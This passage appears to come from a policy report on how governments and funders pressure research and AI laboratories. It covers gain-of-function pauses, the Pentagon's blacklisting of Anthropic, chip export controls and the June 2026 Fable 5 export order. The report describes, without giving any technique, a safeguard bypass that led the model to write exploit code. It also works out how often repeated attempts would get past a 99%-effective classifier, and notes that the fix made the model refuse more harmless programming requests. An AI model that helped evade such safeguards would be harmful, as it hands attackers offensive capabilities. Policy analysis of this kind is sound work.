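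The agency then suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. The agency flagged another 172. NIH's infectious disease staff had listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they thought did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate and the pause temporary.

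Pausing every possible case protects against staff mistakes, but it also stops research that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) objected on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would hamper work on treatments and diagnostics. Studying tuberculosis usually means working with the bacterium, which is different from making it more dangerous. A short pause would have done little harm if reviewers had then cleared the safe projects quickly.

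The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing oversight policy, but the new US Government policy came out after 441 days, on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. If an experiment may meet the policy's definition of such research, researchers must halt it immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered.

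The policy's definition is broad. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that it depends on what an experiment could produce, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens. A list misses new dangers, but researchers can easily check whether their pathogen is on it. Under the new policy, two competent committees could disagree about the same project. The microbiologists' society still had objections, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful work.

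By late 2026 agencies had carried out only part of the order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects paused until the agency issued its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed them as paused in September. One passage of the USG policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The earlier deadline passed on November 17, but NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. If it has not, the first projects have now waited about 17 months for a proper review. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to put the new penalties into every award.

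Plans for privately funded research are further behind. The order called for a strategy and any necessary legislative proposal within 180 days, but the July 2026 policy left further measures to a working group.

### How much a funder can make a laboratory lose

A funder's leverage depends on how much of a laboratory's budget it provides and how easily the laboratory can replace the money. If the funder provides a share s of the budget and the laboratory can replace a fraction r of that money in time, withdrawal costs the laboratory s × (1 − r) of its budget. The first three rows below are invented examples.

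| Laboratory | Share from this funder (s) | Fraction it can replace (r) | Budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| University virus group with few other funders | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| The same group with a foundation ready to help | 80% | 75% | 20% |
| State institute with a small foreign grant | 3% | 0 | 3% |
| Anthropic, losing its Pentagon contract | 0.15% | 0 | 0.15% |

Funders can reduce r by acting together. When several of them refused to pay for mirror bacteria, for instance, a researcher turned down by one could not get the money from another in the group.

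They can also increase s by threatening the whole institution. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science funding, and one of its groups runs a risky project. Losing the project's grant would cost the university $500,000 a year, whereas five years of ineligibility could cost it $1.5 billion. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $1.5 million. The university therefore has a strong reason to supervise the group, but also to abandon related research that is safe. The July 2026 policy extends this pressure to privately funded work by requiring universities that receive federal money to report any risky projects that others pay for.

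The last row of the table uses real figures. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing in November. The contract was worth at most 0.15% of that revenue, and the full $200 million equaled about 26 hours of sales. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the contract could have provided up to 1.8%. A funder can lose most of its influence over a fast-growing company within a year unless its payments grow too.

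The Pentagon could do far more damage by driving away Anthropic's other customers than by ending its own contract. Anthropic has said that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic is suing over its losses, so its figure may be high, but most of the harm clearly came from the ban's effect on other customers.

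### The "supply chain risk" dispute

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* dates its $200 million contract with Anthropic to July of that year. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

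Neither side gave way on those two limits. On February 27, 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Days later Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, and its contractors could no longer use them in Pentagon work, but the rest of the federal government could still buy them.

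The Pentagon argues that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will not refuse a task mid-operation. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He said the two limits apply to broad areas of use, not to particular operations.

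Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, overturned the designation under the first law. That law requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly enforcing limits in a contract did not meet that requirement. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

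On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

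The Washington ruling was enough to keep the ban in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the law provides. The majority had treated any such failings as harmless because a reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court does not appear to have decided by early December.

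The Pentagon was entitled to want a model without these limits, and it could have bought one from another company when the contract ended. The designation went further by making Anthropic's other customers choose between its products and their own Pentagon work. Officials can defend this where a contractor's use of Claude affects a military system, but the majority's reasoning would apply to almost any safeguard that a developer trains into a model. According to a second National Law Review article, a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

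This dispute reverses the usual purpose of graduated pressure, because Anthropic could have ended the pressure only by removing a safeguard. A laboratory facing debarment would also normally have had 30 days to reply before a final decision. Anthropic has kept both limits so far, which it can afford to do with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. A smaller developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might have had to give in. The government has also proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI tool it buys for all lawful purposes, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. If it adopts them, developers that want federal business will face the same demand from the start.

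Companies can sometimes get relief sooner through the courts. The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for American drug firms, to a different blacklist on June 8, 2026. The company sued three days later and won a preliminary injunction on August 7. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) adds that the Pentagon removed the company from the list but remains free to put it back.

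### What investors can do

Investors have the most influence before they hand over their money. They can ask for board seats, outside audits or payments that depend on the developer meeting safety conditions. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if the company did not become a more conventional business within two years. But this condition protected their returns, and investors have seldom used similar terms to demand restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, major investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days.

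The leverage formula applies to investors too. A fund that offers 5% of a financing round has almost no influence if other investors are waiting to take its place. When an investor sells publicly traded shares, the stake passes to someone else and the company keeps the money it raised. Enough sales can lower the share price and make later fundraising more expensive. Shareholders can also propose resolutions, but at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and at Meta, the founders hold a majority of the votes.

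A large investor may achieve more by sharing what it knows than by selling its shares. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays reports that Amazon was the partner that demonstrated a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the test had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. However serious the flaws were, the demonstration led to government action without Amazon having to sell any shares.

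Governments can also stop investors from funding a foreign laboratory. US rules have barred some investments in Chinese AI developers since January 2025. Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026) reports that one current limit applies to AI models trained mainly on biological sequences using at least 10^24 computing operations. A Chinese laboratory can stay below that limit, but it cannot regain American investment by adopting better safeguards, because the rules depend on its nationality and technology. In October 2026, the Treasury proposed extending the rules to biotechnology, and it is accepting comments until December 7.

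## Export controls on chips, cloud computing and named laboratories

A government that cannot cut a foreign laboratory's funding or order it to stop may still control its supplies. For a frontier AI developer, that mainly means chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train the largest models, and the United States has restricted sales of the company's best chips to China since October 2022.

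The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a US Commerce Department agency, controls exports of civilian goods and technology with military uses. It puts pressure on foreign laboratories mostly through their suppliers, which must get an export licence before shipping a controlled item and face penalties if they ship without one.

### How a control reaches a foreign laboratory

A supplier with an order from abroad starts by classifying the item. For AI chips, the classification depends largely on total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for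 Nvidia.

The supplier then checks the destination and the customer. It can send an H100 to a German company in Germany without a licence, but not to a company in China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. The intended use matters too. Even an ordinary pump needs a licence if the supplier knows it will go into a nuclear weapons programme. Finally, the supplier checks whether the customer is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence.

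Chips that need an export licence can still be sold if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application. BIS may review it with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but not the newer B200. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer has adequate security procedures (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

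Suppliers that deliberately violate American export controls risk a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the sale. In 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also cut off a foreign supplier from American goods, which would ruin a data centre that depends on Nvidia chips.

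### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For several years, Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy. A developer in Beijing would send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. As China's direct purchases fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

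BIS responded with a new rule, in force since November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China (including Macau) or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

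The threshold is easier to picture in chips. The conversions below come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Nvidia hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a modest amount of computing power for a frontier developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips similar to the H100 in about two months. The same work would have taken about five months on 758 such chips. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law treats a model as frontier, would take more than ten years on those 758 chips at typical efficiency. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing power for useful experiments and smaller models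 without triggering the new rule, but not enough to train the largest models in a reasonable time.

BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to share work as one facility. Suppose a Malaysian operator has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 700 chips provide about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If a linked site rents the developer another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and the rule applies. Unlinked sites would count separately, so a developer might be able to split its work between unconnected operators. That would suit many small experiments better than one large training run, because chips in a large run must exchange data constantly.

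A second test covers smaller data centres. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. An operator that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer provides only 9.5 million TPP, but it would need a licence under this older rule.

The new rule depends on what suppliers know, so BIS expects them to investigate their customers' customers. A company that sells servers to a foreign data centre has to find out how the centre checks its clients, including who owns them. If the centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a middleman outside China who trains models for a Chinese company. An exception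 covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

Even a data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence before it begins serving a Chinese client on this scale. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case.

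To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS now sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report each transaction to BIS monthly. For other buyers, BIS will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review (2026). This gives the five governments a reason to help, since better cooperation should make licences easier to get.

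Another part tightens the checks on chips that a Chinese company designs and orders from a foreign manufacturer. An order by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had shown how such chips could reach a restricted company. Malay Mail (2025) reported that a TSMC-made chip found in a Huawei AI processor matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, was already on the Entity List.

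The rule doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese developer may therefore still be able to rent more computing power in Texas than in Malaysia, although American authorities could monitor the developer more easily in Texas.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS has partly avoided the problem by regulating the chips and what their owners do with them. Courts may accept this approach more readily for new shipments than for chips that a foreign operator bought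 years ago.

BIS encourages operators that violated the 2023 rule as BIS interprets it to report themselves. Many of them relied on its earlier advice that renting was not an export, and they may now worry that a confession will bring a penalty even if they stop. This fear raises the decision rule's q, the chance of punishment after complying. A promise not to penalise operators that reported by the February deadline would have made cooperation much safer.

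BIS also gave itself a faster tool, the "is informed" letter, which it can use to notify one company that a stated transaction now needs a licence, with immediate effect. An official who learns that a particular data centre is about to serve a military laboratory can stop a shipment there without writing a new rule for everyone.

### Chinese AI developers on the Entity List

Chip controls apply to every company in a country, while the Entity List names individual organisations. On January 16, 2025, BIS added to the list ten companies in the group of Zhipu, a Beijing developer of general-purpose AI models. BIS said they advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" (Federal Register, 2025). Suppliers then needed a licence to send Zhipu anything covered by US export rules, with a presumption that BIS would refuse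 it.

The notice did not include any steps Zhipu could take to get off the list. Any listed organisation can ask to be removed by writing to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department that distrusts a laboratory can keep it on the list indefinitely. If each of four departments had an independent 80% chance of supporting a proposal, a majority would approve it about 82% of the time, but all four would agree only about 41% of the time.

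It is hard to see what evidence Zhipu could offer. It could try to show that it does no work for the armed forces, but the stated objection was to advanced AI research itself, which is the company's business. The notice did not mention how Zhipu tests or protects its models. In May 2024, eight months before it was added to the Entity List, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to set thresholds for severe risks. It was the only developer from mainland China among the first 16 companies to sign.

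Zhipu responded that it had all the core technology it needed and that the blacklisting would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Events have mostly supported this claim, though a company would be expected to reassure its customers. Zhipu continued to release competitive models, and in January 2026 it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong and released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. The blacklisting probably added little to its difficulties because every company based in China already needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips.

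In March 2025 BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, for allegedly contributing to the Chinese military, the same reason it gave for listing Zhipu. A year earlier the academy had helped host a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI. Neither listing shows that American officials disregarded military links, but the two cases would have given a Chinese laboratory no reason to expect better treatment for investing in safety.

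DeepSeek, a better-known developer, had not been listed as of June 2026. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. Officials feared raising tension with Beijing, which controls most of the world's supply of rare earth minerals. A US official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips.

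Trade bargaining has also weakened the list's effect on subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation. It suspended the rule two months later, when China agreed to suspend export restrictions on rare earths. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until January 2027. For now, a listed developer may be able to set up a subsidiary under a new name and buy through it until BIS notices, although suppliers are supposed to be suspicious of such customers.

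Zhipu is therefore on the list, while DeepSeek, which has faced more serious public accusations, is not. To Chinese laboratories, the chance of being listed must seem to depend more on relations between the United States and China than on their own conduct.

### India's nuclear laboratories

The record of removals is much longer for India. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and that November the United States restricted exports to many Indian nuclear, missile and military organisations. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, put the sanctions into effect through *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998).

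American officials told India's government, but not its laboratories, what they wanted. They asked India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop producing material for bombs, limit its missiles and tighten its own export controls. India never signed the treaty or stopped producing the material. It did announce a halt to testing soon after the explosions, but that was months before the November listings, so the listings could not have caused it.

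The US Bureau of Export Administration began removing names anyway, taking 51 Indian organisations off the list in March 2000. President George W. Bush waived the sanctions on India and Pakistan on September 22, 2001, 11 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed both countries' help. More organisations came off the list with the waiver, according to the bureau's *India and Pakistan* (2001).

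The next removals were part of a more deliberate exchange, a series of reciprocal steps that the two governments agreed on in January 2004 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *India*, 2004). India took measures to prevent the spread of weapons technology and to ensure that buyers complied with American export rules. The United States then removed the headquarters of India's space agency and made it easier to sell equipment to nuclear power plants under international inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) announced further removals when the governments completed the series. The United States removed most of India's defence and space organisations after an agreement in November 2010, according to *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls*.

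BIS kept three organisations on its list until January 16, 2025: Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, whose scientists had helped to design India's nuclear weapons. It removed them in the same notice that listed Zhipu, citing closer cooperation on energy and more secure supplies of critical minerals. In the notice, BIS acknowledged that India had tested and possessed nuclear weapons. Reactors outside international inspection, plants for enriching and reprocessing fuel, and heavy-water plants stayed on the list. Suppliers still need a licence for anything they know is for nuclear weapons work.

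The laboratories came off the list without giving up the research that had put them there. The United States had changed its mind about India, partly because it wanted a partner against China. If the aim was to end India's weapons programme, the case looks like a failure. The reciprocal steps worked better for a narrower aim, since India strengthened its export laws and placed more of its civilian reactors under inspection. However, India also wanted access to foreign nuclear fuel and reactors, which mattered much more to it than removals from the Entity List.

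An Indian laboratory had little to gain by changing its own behaviour, because its government was doing the bargaining. But the gradual removals let both governments test each other's good faith without risking much. Zhipu has no comparable series of steps to follow, either through its government or on its own.

### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the chip controls aim to limit China's ability to modernise its military. That aim is a reason to slow Chinese AI development, whether or not a particular laboratory is careful.

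Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on more than 500 machines and found about 75% of their computing performance in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so they would probably be ahead even without controls. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

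Smuggling has reduced the effect of the export controls. In a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as the H100, their combined computing power would be about 185 times the remote-access threshold.

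More recent cases suggest the problem has continued. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia B300 chips were found in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom. US policymakers are also examining Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Reuters report on DeepSeek added that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities but had not put the companies on the Entity List.

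China's own chips are a partial substitute. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If the middle estimate for smuggling is about right, smuggled Nvidia chips may have mattered almost as much as Huawei's entire output, because they were more powerful. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's chips anywhere risked breaking US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but the warning has little force inside China.

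Critics argue that the controls speed up this substitution by giving Huawei a protected market, and Zhipu's use of Huawei chips suggests they are partly right. But the Chinese government wanted an independent chip industry long before 2022, and controls on chipmaking equipment have made one harder to build. The lost sales also leave Nvidia with less money for research.

The resulting gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026.

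Such a small gap is weak evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. Chinese developers have also learned from their rivals' models. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had secretly extracted capabilities from Claude to improve their own models. A developer needs much less computing power to catch up this way than the original research required, but taking the lead is harder.

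The shortage of computing power and Liang's complaint suggest that the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Seven months is a reasonable upper guess for the delay in reaching a given level of capability, unless Chinese developers would have overtaken the Americans by now without the controls. The controls may have a larger effect on how much AI is used, because a company short of chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer AI agents even when its best model is good.

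The remote-access rule could increase the delay by closing the easiest lawful alternative to buying chips. It is too new to judge, and its success will depend on how many licences BIS grants after February. In the same year BIS made it easier to sell some chips directly to China, which tends to shorten the delay.

### Have they made laboratories more careful?

Export controls can slow a laboratory without making it safer. If a developer reaches a dangerous threshold seven months later with the same safeguards, the controls have only delayed the danger. They can still reduce the risk in the meantime, as revoking a licence does, because a laboratory cannot run experiments without the chips they require.

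The current controls are badly designed for changing a laboratory's behaviour. A Chinese developer that published a strict safety framework and let outsiders test its models would still face the same chip controls. Under the decision rule, tightening them would therefore give it hardly any more reason to be careful.

BIS never promised that the controls would make AI research safer, so it would be unfair to judge them only by that aim. Some supporters, however, claim an indirect safety benefit: if Chinese developers are further behind, American ones can slow down without losing their lead. A lead of seven months would be much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training. This argument is weakened by the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are often closer to one another than to any Chinese rival, so holding back DeepSeek does not reduce the competition between them.

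The controls might also make some Chinese laboratories less careful. A developer with few chips has to choose between using them to train its next model and using them to test the current one, and testing brings in no customers. There is no good evidence on how often this happens. Weak safeguards at a Chinese developer could equally result from domestic competition or a different view of the risks.

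BIS could keep the controls and make them serve this second aim better. The January 2026 policy already makes some chip sales depend on the buyer's security procedures, and BIS will review remote-access licences case by case. It could license a stated amount of computing power to a laboratory that accepts independent safety tests, and renew the licence only if the tests continue. The licence would have to offer enough computing power to persuade the laboratory, but that computing power would also help it build more capable models and possibly help the Chinese military. Someone would also have to check the laboratory's safeguards in China, which would be very difficult without the Chinese government's consent.

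## Export controls on models and research findings

Export law can also restrict what a laboratory produces, such as an AI model or a scientific paper. It can apply to a laboratory in the government's own country, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export wherever it happens. If an American company shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, it has made a "deemed export" to Canada.

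In June 2026 the US Commerce Department became the first authority to use export law to cut off access to an AI model. The Dutch government had used similar rules in 2012 against a paper on bird flu.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards that blocked most requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to approved partners for defensive security work.

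Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that after the government learned of this, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible problem, and that it believed the dispute was a misunderstanding.

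At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required an export licence before anyone, anywhere in the world, who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident could use either model, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

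Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown then negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei, who had clashed with the administration, took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. Officials told the company privately that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns.

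On June 26 Lutnick again allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, since the government could check a list of organisations but not the whole public.

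Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

### How serious was the flaw?

Sacks claimed that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed senior official made a similar charge, saying the company's response to the concerns had led to the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

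Officials had some reason to worry. In April Anthropic itself had said that an earlier Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release widely. Fable 5 was the first public model of that class, and its safeguards were the main barrier between ordinary users and those abilities. A way around those safeguards could have been serious even if the first person to find it had done little damage.

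Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. The eight included the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

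Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. They could not show what a more determined attacker might have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and that nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

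The government has not published its evidence. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

That answer is hard to reconcile with CAISI's later findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their opinion supports Anthropic's claim that this gap was small, but it does not prove that the order was unnecessary, because strong safeguards can still have a gap.

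Anthropic fixed the problem within 18 days, which counts against the company. If officials asked for a fix before June 12, as Sacks says, Anthropic could apparently have provided one, although perhaps not within days. In a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to respond, and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Without answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the order followed a real refusal or replaced a negotiation that had barely begun.

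The available evidence suggests that the flaw was minor and that a worldwide shutdown was disproportionate. The case for the order would be stronger if the government had evidence that the bypass could be extended to more dangerous tasks.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look harmful. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

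A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts would be weak protection against someone who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk should be lower in practice, because Anthropic monitors for misuse and says that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

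The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to refuse many probably innocent requests, and security professionals had complained that this interfered with defensive work. The fix therefore made the model somewhat less useful to the people best placed to repair software.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government.

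| Commitment | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
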